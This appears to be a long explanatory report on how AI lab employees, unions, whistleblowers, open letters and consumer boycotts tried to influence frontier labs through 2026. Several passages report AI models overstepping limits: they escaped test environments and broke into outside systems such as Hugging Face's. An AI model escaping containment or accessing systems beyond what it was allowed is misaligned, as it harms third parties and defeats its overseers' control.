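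The workers want Google to stop the US and Israeli militaries from using its AI and to restore its old promise on weapons and surveillance. They also want an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse projects on moral grounds (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*).

Google rejected voluntary recognition on 20 May but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service, according to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026). The talks failed, and on 12 November the CWU and a second union, Unite, applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, a public body that can require an employer to recognise a union. A CWU officer complained that management had treated the talks as an "administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith, according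 to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), a summary of a WIRED article.

The committee first checks whether the unions have enough support to proceed. It must then settle the bargaining unit, the group of employees the unions would negotiate for, which can require a separate hearing. The Wikimedia Foundation's British staff had to go through such a hearing in October, as Wiki Workers United's *UK bargaining unit scope negotiation goes to arbitration* (2026) describes. Estimates of the unit's size at DeepMind range from 1,000 to 1,200 people.

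A ballot usually follows. Under the old rules, a union needed a majority of the votes cast and the support of at least 40% of the whole bargaining unit, or 480 people in a unit of 1,200. The Employment Rights Act 2025 abolishes the 40% requirement, so a simple majority of voters is enough. If only 600 of the 1,200 voted, the union could win with 301 votes.

Even so, unions can wait a long time for recognition and lose. The CWU applied for recognition at an Apple shop in Cambridge in May 2025, and the Central Arbitration Committee rejected the application in June 2026 (*Recognition Decision*, 2026). Steinhorn wrote on 1 December in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that DeepMind staff would vote soon, but gave no date.

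Winning recognition would not oblige Google to negotiate about military contracts. Recognition through the committee covers pay, hours and holidays, and Unite the Union's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asks to bargain only on those subjects. Google's lawyers have made this point to the organisers, and they are right about the law. An employer may agree to discuss other subjects but does not have to.

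The unions could still call a strike, even without recognition. But British law protects strikers only when the dispute is mainly about their own employment, such as their pay or the work their employer assigns them. A strike for the right to refuse a military project might therefore be protected, but one demanding that Google stop serving the Israeli army probably would not be.

The CWU has spoken of "research strikes", in which staff would stop working on products such as Gemini. Liguori thinks the labs could not withstand a strike, but told Steinhorn that one was not close. The organisers have an advantage over most of Google's workforce because DeepMind, they say, worries about losing researchers and has not laid anyone off for years. The weak job market may therefore matter less in London than Laura Nolan's account suggests.

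### Microsoft and the Israeli surveillance unit

In 2025 Microsoft went further than Google has since Maven. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told staff that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported on 6 August that Unit 8200, a military surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's servers to store vast numbers of recordings of Palestinians' phone calls.

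Employees had been protesting for more than a year by then. A group called No Azure for Apartheid, named after Microsoft's cloud service, had circulated petitions and interrupted executives' speeches, and Microsoft had fired several of its members. In May 2025 the company said it had found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza, and it kept the contracts. Nine days after the Guardian's article, it opened a new inquiry with an outside law firm. Microsoft withdrew the services six weeks later.

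This timing makes the press report the most likely immediate cause. Smith himself credited the Guardian, explaining that its reporters had information Microsoft could not get without looking at a customer's data. But he had good reason not to credit protesters whose colleagues he had dismissed. In the weeks between the article and the decision, employees and their supporters camped at the company's headquarters and occupied Smith's office. The protests probably made the story harder to ignore, but a year of them had achieved little before the article appeared. Employees may have mattered more as sources, because the Guardian relied partly on leaked Microsoft documents and on people inside the company.

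The concession was narrow, since Microsoft kept its other work for the Israeli military. Unit 8200 reportedly moved its data off Microsoft's servers soon after the August article and planned to transfer it to Amazon.

Microsoft could also act without writing a new rule, because its standard terms already prohibited mass surveillance of civilians. Employees who exposed a similar use of Gemini by the Pentagon would have a weaker case, because Google has agreed to allow every lawful use. Anyone who leaked details from a classified network would also risk prison.

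## What has changed when AI lab staff spoke out about safety?

The most successful staff revolt at a frontier lab brought Sam Altman back to OpenAI in November 2023. It was not about safety or military work. The board of the non-profit that controlled the company had fired him on a Friday, saying he had not been consistently candid with the directors. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter demanding that the remaining directors reverse the decision and resign, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, who had by then signed the staff letter.

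### Why the revolt succeeded

OpenAI's board could have replaced a few dozen employees, but not 97% of the workforce. Signing the letter was also fairly safe. According to the letter, which Personnel Today reprinted in part, Microsoft's job offer covered everyone at OpenAI, and the signers said only that they "may choose to resign". The threat was never tested, so it is unclear how many would have left.

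Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of staff shares at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the company's value early that year. The sale was unlikely to go ahead without Altman. Investors stood to lose as well. Fortune (2023) wrote that one venture capital firm had reportedly helped draft the staff petition, and South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* described investors' efforts to bring Altman back. The board therefore faced pressure from its staff, its investors and Microsoft, its main supplier of computing.

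A campaign for more caution would have few of these advantages. Employees who ask a lab to slow down are asking their colleagues to put their equity at risk, and investors would probably take the other side. The revolt may even have set safety back. The directors' formal duty was to OpenAI's mission of building AI that benefits humanity, and the signers complained, among other things, that the board had told managers that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with that mission. Whatever the merits of dismissing Altman, the revolt could deter later boards from trying something similar.

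### OpenAI's exit agreements

Six months later, former employees won a smaller concession that did relate to safety. It gave them more freedom to talk about the company's conduct but did not change that conduct.

OpenAI paid its staff partly in equity units that vested, or were earned, over several years. It gave people who left a document to sign, which contained a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (a non-disparagement agreement) and forbade them to reveal that the promise existed. Anyone who did not sign within 60 days could lose all their vested units. So could anyone who signed and later criticised OpenAI, as two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, complained in a 2024 letter to Altman. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the sales it organised, which were normally their only chance to sell their units.

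The secrecy also misled outsiders, who could not tell a former employee with no complaints from one who had promised to keep quiet.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement and mentioned this on the forum LessWrong. His refusal put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk, according to AIWI, a non-profit that supports whistleblowers in AI. On 17 May, the news site Vox described the agreements in detail. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the clause allowing it to do so. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI this power. On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and released them from the non-disparagement promise unless it bound both sides.

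William Saunders, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* that OpenAI had not said whether it would still shut critics out of share sales. The company soon promised current and former staff equal terms in those sales.

The press reports almost certainly caused this concession. OpenAI had used the agreements for years and dropped them six days after the first article. It also gave up very little by dropping them, since by its own account it had never cancelled anyone's equity, and keeping the clause would have worried researchers it hoped to hire. But the reports depended on an employee who was prepared to lose most of his savings and on someone who leaked the documents.

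### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees, 11 from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that AI companies know far more than anyone else about the risks of their systems and have financial reasons not to share it, so employees are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names, which suggests that the end of the exit agreements had not made them feel safe.

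The signers asked AI companies to accept four principles:

1. Companies would not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding vested pay.
2. They would provide an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff raise concerns publicly, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other routes had failed.

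OpenAI had largely met the first demand before the letter appeared. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, released the people who had signed them, and later promised not to use such terms to discourage safety criticism. Google DeepMind did not agree to ease its lifelong ban on criticism until 2026, and then only for new hires. Meta and xAI do not appear to have made any comparable promise.

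Companies have only partly met the second demand. OpenAI replied to the letter that it already had an anonymous hotline, and Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its safety policy anonymously. These reports go to people inside the company, but the signers had also wanted a channel to an independent body. The third demand is hard to check from outside. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, so others can at least compare its conduct with its rules.

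No frontier lab seems to have accepted the fourth, which is understandable because it would let an employee decide that the internal process had failed and then publish company secrets. As a compromise, the signers proposed that staff would have to try a proper anonymous process first, once one existed. But a company that agreed would still give up its main legal protection against leaks.

Managers can ignore a warning even when it reaches them through a good reporting channel. OpenAI employees warned that the company supervised its model tests too loosely, but executives dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases, according to a New York Times report of 29 September 2026 summarised in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). By the time of the report, OpenAI's models had broken into outside systems during tests, so the staff had identified a real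 weakness, but their warnings had made little difference.

### Warnings about dangers that break no law

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report that their employer has broken a rule, but in AI a practice can be dangerous and still legal. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) discusses a breach that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in which its models escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen the breach and warned a government agency, it is unclear whether any US law would have protected them from being fired, because running a test with weak containment is not obviously illegal.

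California's SB 53, a frontier AI law in force since January 2026, partly closes this gap. It forbids developers of the largest models to punish or gag certain employees who tell the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible person within the company about a specific and substantial danger to the public. But the danger must come from a "catastrophic" risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. An engineer worried that a model might break into one start-up's servers would struggle to show that the danger meets this threshold.

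The law also covers only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, so someone who trains models and notices a problem may not be covered. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, says late amendments narrowed the group. SB 53 does require large developers to run an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates, which makes part of the "Right to Warn" letter's second demand a legal duty. It does not protect people who go to the press, as Kokotajlo did.

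Three Republican and three Democratic U.S. senators introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect workers who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no catastrophe or broken law is involved. The same standard has protected federal employees for decades. A worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back and receive double the lost pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*, which still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026.

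That month two of its sponsors, Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons, proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the proposal its best chance of a vote. The amendment would also cover contractors, whom labs often use for testing. The bill protects warnings to officials and managers, not to the public. Even if "substantial and specific" is vague and invites false alarms, as employers could object, a mistaken warning would lead to an awkward inquiry and would not expose a company's secrets.

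**Europe.** Since August 2026, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive has covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It also protects contractors, former staff and, in some cases, people who go public, such as when they have told the authorities and nothing happened. The directive still depends on a breach of law, but the AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks, so ignoring a danger can itself be a breach. This may be a better solution than the American ones because it gives regulators something to enforce once they receive a warning. It is doubtful how much the directive helps researchers in San Francisco.

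British law protects workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken a law, and it overrides contracts that would stop them from reporting the danger. DeepMind's staff in London therefore have broader protection than most of their American colleagues, at least when they report to their employer or a regulator.

Employers rarely admit to retaliation, which weakens all these laws in practice. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague and that her objections played no part in the dismissal. She denied the accusation. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody outside the company can establish what happened in such a case, and that other employees may draw their own conclusions and keep quiet.

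### *Pacing the Frontier*

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest statement AI staff have made about safety, appeared on 28 July, about a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Fear of retaliation did not stop staff from signing, because their bosses signed too. The signers warn that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They argue that each company and country is under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone.

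They make a single one-sentence request, for the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools that would let people "deliberately pace" the automation of AI research. The statement does not define these tools, but they would presumably include ways for outsiders to verify what a company or country is training, since nobody could otherwise trust a rival's promise to slow down.

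The letter had 1,134 signatures at its launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). The total soon reached 1,171, then 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Twelve of the first 20 signatories listed were chief officers, co-founders or vice-presidents, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the letter (Stan, 2026). Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond (ABC7, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

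*Pacing the Frontier* is mostly lobbying, if staff pressure means asking a company for something it would rather not give. Its signers address the government, ask nothing of their employers, and do not threaten to leave or stop work. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said that "they don't want a pause" but do want the option of one later (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

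The companies also had commercial reasons to want a more predictable policy. In the two months before the letter, the government had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of another, and it had published few rules. An international system that bound every developer would suit the leading labs better than sudden orders aimed at one of them.

The signers could have made a harder demand by asking OpenAI to apply its own safety policy, which commits it to pause development if a model reaches a "critical" level of risk before adequate controls exist. Several outside experts told Fortune that the Hugging Face breach may have crossed that line. OpenAI did not confirm whether it had, though it did withdraw the unreleased model involved from research use. Applying the policy would not have required a treaty or help from Washington. But management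 would have been much less likely to endorse such a letter, and some of the 1,324 signers would probably have declined to sign it.

There is still a reasonable case for the letter. If each lab would slow down only when the others did, then pressing one lab is pointless and a government is the right body to ask. Executives signed this letter, so it also avoids a weakness of the February letter on military AI. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that coordination may be necessary. He added in a personal comment that he would like labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government gets involved, but the letter does not include that demand on the companies.

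The signatures could still be used to put pressure on the companies later. If Anthropic or OpenAI opposes a law that would create the tools they endorsed, their employees can cite the letter. But somebody would first have to propose such a law, and the request is vague enough for a company to say that it supports pacing but not this version of it. OpenAI had already shown that signing such a letter commits a company to little. That same month, it also signed an open letter defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These models are much harder to control after release, so a system for slowing AI would probably have to restrict some of them.

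### The US government's response

About a week after the letter appeared, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration was working with AI companies on safety measures it kept secret. Members of Congress called the administration's approach "ad hoc". The Hugging Face breach may have done more than the letter to prompt the talks.

In September President Trump dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax" and promised that his administration would not hinder the industry's growth. On 29 September, after further breaches by AI models and an essay by Amodei calling for a slower pace, he signed an accord with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (the merged company that now includes xAI) and Nvidia. According to Lau and colleagues, the companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams, independent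 auditors and an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the accord is voluntary and that the vice-president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

Outside auditors could be useful if companies give them real access. But *Pacing the Frontier* called for an international effort to make a slowdown possible, and the accord's commitments bind only American companies and include no mechanism for a slowdown. Roughly as one would expect from lobbying, the government gave the industry a form of oversight that its leaders were willing to sign.

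Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills in September. Other senators from both parties were negotiating a separate bill that month. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that, according to people familiar with the talks who spoke to the news site Semafor, this bill was largely motivated by Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic rather than the letter that more than 1,300 of Coxon's peers had signed six weeks earlier.

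## Should staff who fear AI quit the labs that build it?

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after four months there. He had come from OpenAI, and at both companies he researched pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He announced his departure in seven posts on X, which Revkin (2026) reprinted in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic*. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives".

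Coxon says that many people at OpenAI have not grasped how much is at stake. He says that Anthropic's staff have, but that they believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared that a company under pressure to race would end up cutting corners.

An Anthropic researcher quit with a warning about AI labs two months before any of his equity in the company would have vested. He still has equity in OpenAI, so a slowdown could cost him money, which makes it hard to dismiss his warning as self-interested. He also said he was leaving the industry, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

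Fortune (2026) complained that posts like Coxon's leave the public anxious and unsure what to do next. Coxon did mention agreements between American labs and perhaps a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, but only in a sentence or two. In the last post he asked lab researchers whether they should put their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions", but he did not ask them to quit.

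### The colleagues who agreed

Other researchers had resigned with similar warnings, but this time two people who still worked at Anthropic publicly backed Coxon, the researcher who left, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. One of them, Evan Hubinger, leads the company's research on alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend. He wrote that Coxon was correct about what people at Anthropic believe, and put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one.

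Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He thought companies kept building because they were under commercial pressure and feared that less responsible competitors would overtake them.

Both men confirmed Coxon's description of the danger and of what staff think about it. Hubinger did not accept the charge of irresponsibility, since he also wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best. His 10% is a personal guess, but researchers had given similar estimates before. In a 2022 survey cited by Nolan, the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance of human extinction or something similarly bad, and 10% when asked specifically about losing control of AI. But few members of the public had heard the person responsible for solving the problem at a leading lab admit that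 it was unsolved.

### Benton, Robinson and earlier departures

Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August, before Coxon resigned, to join METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI companies' systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he argues that governments will not be willing to restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what those companies are doing. A lab could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. Benton wants companies to report safety incidents and near-misses, disclose how fast their models are improving, and let outsiders check whether their safety policies meet a minimum standard. He also thinks that labs need legal protection to slow down together, because an agreement between competitors could break antitrust law.

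David Robinson left OpenAI after three and a half years, during which he wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. In an essay in The Atlantic on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). He criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system and strengthens the safeguards when problems emerge (The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, 2026), an approach that works only if the early problems are small enough to survive.

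Robinson wants labs to run more like nuclear power plants and busy airports, with backup systems that catch human error, and he doubts that new rules would be enough without a change of culture. He told NPR that the "culture is broken" at OpenAI (Simon, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*). OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, but this does not really address his objection to the habit of strengthening them after the fact.

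CNN (2026) reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February with a warning that "the world is in peril", and that two co-founders of xAI quit within 24 hours of each other the same week.

### What the resignations changed

Coxon's first post had 169 million views within five days. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024, in which he complained that safety had come second to "shiny products", reached about 6 million, and Sharma's about 1 million. These figures come from *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), by the blogger paddo, who thinks Coxon's warning spread because current staff confirmed it. Newport, in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found the colleagues' replies more shocking than the resignation. Paddo's explanation is plausible, but good publicity also helped. The Wall Street Journal published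 an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his first post appeared, and three accounts that cover AI policy shared the post within 15 minutes.

The summer's hacking incidents probably explain at least as much. By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced that their models had broken out of test environments and into real computer systems, as PBS noted in its report on Coxon. This gave Coxon's readers a concrete example of what he was warning about, which Leike's readers lacked in 2024. Coxon thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between labs more feasible. *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council* that month referred to a "global awakening" and linked it to the behaviour of AI agents.

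**Politics.** Senator Ted Cruz called Coxon's posts "scary as hell". The best evidence of a political effect is Semafor's report about the bipartisan Senate bill, though it relies on unnamed sources. But when Coxon resigned, AI staff had already published *Pacing the Frontier*, and members of Congress, including Bernie Sanders, were already pursuing a ban on superintelligence, as BetaKit's *Are AI labs "gambling with our lives"?* noted at the time.

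In earlier online debates, some people who wanted safety researchers to leave Anthropic predicted that governments would act decisively if researchers quit publicly and put the risk of extinction above 10%. The events of September 2026 nearly tested this prediction, although the person who gave the figure kept his job. The US government responded with a voluntary accord.

Anthropic told CBS that it had some of the strongest safeguards in the industry, and OpenAI declined to comment to three news outlets. On 13 September, Dario Amodei said of Coxon on CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Amodei had published an essay the day before in favour of a slower pace, but he did not adopt the temporary ban that Coxon had suggested. paddo concludes that the remark "cost nothing and changed nothing". But it did make it harder for Anthropic to portray Coxon as a crank, as companies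 often try to do with people who leave angry.

OpenAI had already paused parts of its frontier development because of the Hugging Face attack when Coxon resigned, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). In the weeks after his resignation, it cancelled a new model and stopped training its most advanced ones. The News International attributes the cancellation to safety problems that OpenAI found in testing. The uproar may have given more influence to staff who wanted to stop, but the test results are enough to explain the cancellation.

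A lab whose reputation among researchers had worsened would first see more candidates turn down its offers, but labs do not publish those numbers. Investors do not seem to have minded much, since Anthropic's record share offering, reported by CBS News, went ahead in November.

### Bengio's appeal

On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work.

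Bengio first admits that for years he played down colleagues' warnings because he wanted to continue the work he loved, and that he turned to reducing the risks only after ChatGPT appeared. He says he is not judging those who stay. He grants that there are "real reasons to continue", above all that lab employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he asks them to consider whether they want to take part in something that may be pushing humanity towards the brink.

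Bengio mainly argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with the companies' aim of making the next model easier to ship. Chief executives reply that shareholders and competitors leave them little choice, and that their company or their country has to win the race. Bengio rejects this because he thinks that no company, and neither the United States nor China, is ready to safely build the AI they are racing to develop. He also does not expect enough regulation in time, but individual researchers can still choose where to work.

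Bengio also offers them an alternative in LawZero, a Montreal non-profit he founded in 2025 to try to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he writes that LawZero and groups like it now lack time "and people like you". The letter is therefore partly a recruitment notice, and his own project gains if readers agree with him. His interest isn't the usual financial one, because LawZero has no shareholders, but it is a reason to judge the two halves of his argument separately. A researcher could accept that lab safety work does too little and still doubt that LawZero would do more. Some critics think its approach may arrive too late, because frontier models are improving so fast and cost so much to match.

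Even if safety teams are failing to slow the race, that does not mean it would slow if they left.

### The case for staying

People who stay usually believe that one resignation will not stop the technology. If a handful of companies are going to build superintelligence anyway, a few decisions inside them, such as whether to delay a release after a bad test, may determine how safely it happens. It is then better for worried people to take part in those decisions. Hubinger, who thinks the risk of extinction exceeds 10%, still works on alignment at a company that he believes is trying its best.

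Labs also have the unreleased models and computing power that safety researchers need for their experiments. Even researchers with no influence learn what the companies are doing, and can use that knowledge later. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, an essay from an online forum, adds that many people respect the opinions of former lab employees, and gives the example of an OpenAI whistleblower who testified to a Senate committee.

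Staff seem to be swayed most by concern about who would replace them. Benton says many of the safety researchers he knows feel trapped, because they can either stop and watch less conscientious people take over, or continue and risk taking part in enormous harm. If everyone who fears AI left a lab, it could lose its internal critics, as Hirschman's railway lost its most demanding customers.

### Replies to the case for staying

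Robinson had about as much inside influence as a safety employee could hope for, and he concluded that the culture was broken. OpenAI's executives had also overridden staff who warned about loosely supervised tests. Joe Rogero argues in *Several promising software engineers have asked me* that people who join a lab intending to do only safety research misunderstand its priorities and incentives, because its main output is research that makes models more capable. This evidence is somewhat one-sided, because the public hears about warnings that executives ignored far more often than about risky plans that someone talked them out of.

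Inside information is of limited use to the public if the people who have it cannot share it. Benton therefore proposes moving the checking outside the companies. But METR and similar evaluators depend on what the labs agree to show them, at least until the law requires more, and they will need contacts inside the labs who know what to ask for.

The replacement argument holds only if the lab can find someone nearly as good, that person cares less about safety, and caring makes a difference in the job. The third condition is doubtful for many jobs. Someone who makes pretraining more efficient has little say in deciding when a model is safe to release, however worried they are. The first is also doubtful, given what labs pay to recruit researchers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) reported that frequent departures can interrupt projects, unsettle colleagues and leave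 labs paying repeatedly for the same small circle of people.

Everyone at every lab can make the same argument, and all of them then carry on, including those who would rather everybody stopped. Coxon described this to Time as an "atmosphere of almost resignation".

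## What did the campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions achieve?

The QuitGPT campaign set out to take advantage of how easily customers can leave ChatGPT. They can cancel in a few minutes and switch to another chatbot, while researchers who leave a lab on principle may give up a career and a fortune. The campaign began in January 2026, after public records revealed that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had each given $12.5 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund that supports President Trump, according to TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott*.

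### How the campaign grew

The organisers told Psst.org, a non-profit for technology whistleblowers, that their first Instagram post drew 20 million views (*Raving Against the Machine*, published in May). Other people joined because the US immigration agency, ICE, was screening job applicants' résumés with a tool built on an OpenAI model. TechRadar called this connection tenuous, and helping ICE hire staff is quite different from helping it deport people, but the agency was facing fierce criticism at the time.

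Some people who left ChatGPT had no political motive and would have left without a boycott. Tom's Guide's *700,000 users are ditching ChatGPT* describes developers who were tired of long-winded, moralising answers, and Altman had admitted that OpenAI "screwed up" the writing in recent updates.

QuitGPT wanted OpenAI's executives to stop donating to Trump and to the technology industry's political funds. It also wanted the company to refuse to supply AI for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. The organisers said they would continue the boycott until somebody had verified that OpenAI had met these demands. They encouraged people to switch chatbots rather than give up AI. According to *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026), they recommended Gemini, Claude and privacy-focused chatbots such as Lumo and Confer, but warned against Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's platform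 X.

The campaign grew fastest after OpenAI announced its Pentagon deal on 27 February. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reported that demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on 3 March. By May the organisers had supporters at several universities. One supporter, at Edinburgh, had collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel a contract worth over a million dollars a year. That contract would be worth more than 4,000 individual subscriptions.

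In June QuitGPT issued a statement about OpenAI's plans to list its shares, according to Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT*. The campaign seems to have attracted much less attention since then.

### Related boycotts

The marketing professor Scott Galloway started a separate campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, early in 2026. It asked people to cancel subscriptions or delete apps from ten large consumer technology companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft (Fortune, 2026). Galloway chose companies that he thought had unusual influence over the economy and over Trump. He hoped that lost subscribers would unsettle the stock market and prompt the president to respond, according to Attack of the Fanboy. OpenAI could not have met Galloway's demand, because it was directed at the White House. QuitGPT's organisers say that he later turned the whole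 campaign against ChatGPT, partly because of their example.

Neither campaign was mainly about the danger of losing control of AI. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, called for a boycott over that danger on 9 September, the day after Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic. He argues in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) that the frontier labs are knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without the public's consent. His main evidence is Evan Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

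Marcus's boycott of all generative AI would keep customers from simply moving to another lab, but participants would have to do without a chatbot. That is a much bigger sacrifice than QuitGPT required, since its supporters could keep using a chatbot of similar quality.

### What the organisers counted

QuitGPT's published totals rose very quickly, but the organisers changed what they were counting.

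| When | Total | Who was included | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 17,000 | People who signed a pledge that they had cancelled or would cancel | TechRadar |
| Later in February | 700,000 | People who pledged to cancel | Tom's Guide |
| 2 March | 1.5 million | People who cancelled, shared boycott messages or signed up on the website | Farrant |
| First week of March | 2.5 million | People who cancelled, pledged to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of the boycott | FOX 4 |
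| May | 4.5 million | People who joined through social media or the petition | *Raving Against the Machine* |

All five totals come from the organisers, and nobody outside the campaign has verified them. From March onwards, the totals counted people who shared a post as well as people who cancelled, and those who shared a post may never have paid for ChatGPT or even used it. In its introduction to the interview, Psst.org says the campaign mobilised over four million people to cancel their subscriptions, which is far more than the organisers claimed.

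They estimate that QuitGPT directly caused over 200,000 cancellations of paid plans. They did not explain how they arrived at this figure, and Psst.org did not verify it. Assuming that about 5% of the 4.5 million were paying customers, roughly the share among all ChatGPT users, would give a similar figure, but that may be a coincidence.

The figure of 200,000 cancellations is at least plausible. In early March, 4% of American adults said they paid for ChatGPT themselves, according to the *Epoch AI / Ipsos National AI Usage Survey* (2026). That is about 11 million people, so 200,000 would be just under 2% of them if everyone who cancelled lived in the United States.

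The boycott's effect would also be small compared with ordinary turnover. The research firm YipitData used email receipts to follow some 41,000 Americans who were paying for ChatGPT but not Claude in December 2025. *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* reports that 80.4% of them were still paying for ChatGPT six months later. If the other 11 million or so subscribers cancelled at the same rate, about two million people stopped paying in those six months for all reasons combined, and the boycott would account for roughly one in ten of them. The panel is not perfectly representative, and YipitData may have missed some cancellations, so the true share could be lower.

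### App uninstalls

The most widely repeated figure, a 295% rise in uninstalls, comes from a better source, *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published for the analytics firm Sensor Tower. The figure covers only the United States and means that nearly four times as many people removed the app on Saturday 28 February as on the day before. From 28 February to 3 March, average daily uninstalls were three times as high as in the previous month.

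Lee doesn't give the number of uninstalls, and a large percentage increase can start from a small base. Most people who delete the app were using it for free, and those who pay keep paying until they cancel the subscription separately. Lee reports that ChatGPT had only 2% fewer daily app users in the US that Sunday compared with the previous week, though visits to its website were down 17%. Worldwide, its daily users rose by 3% on the Monday.

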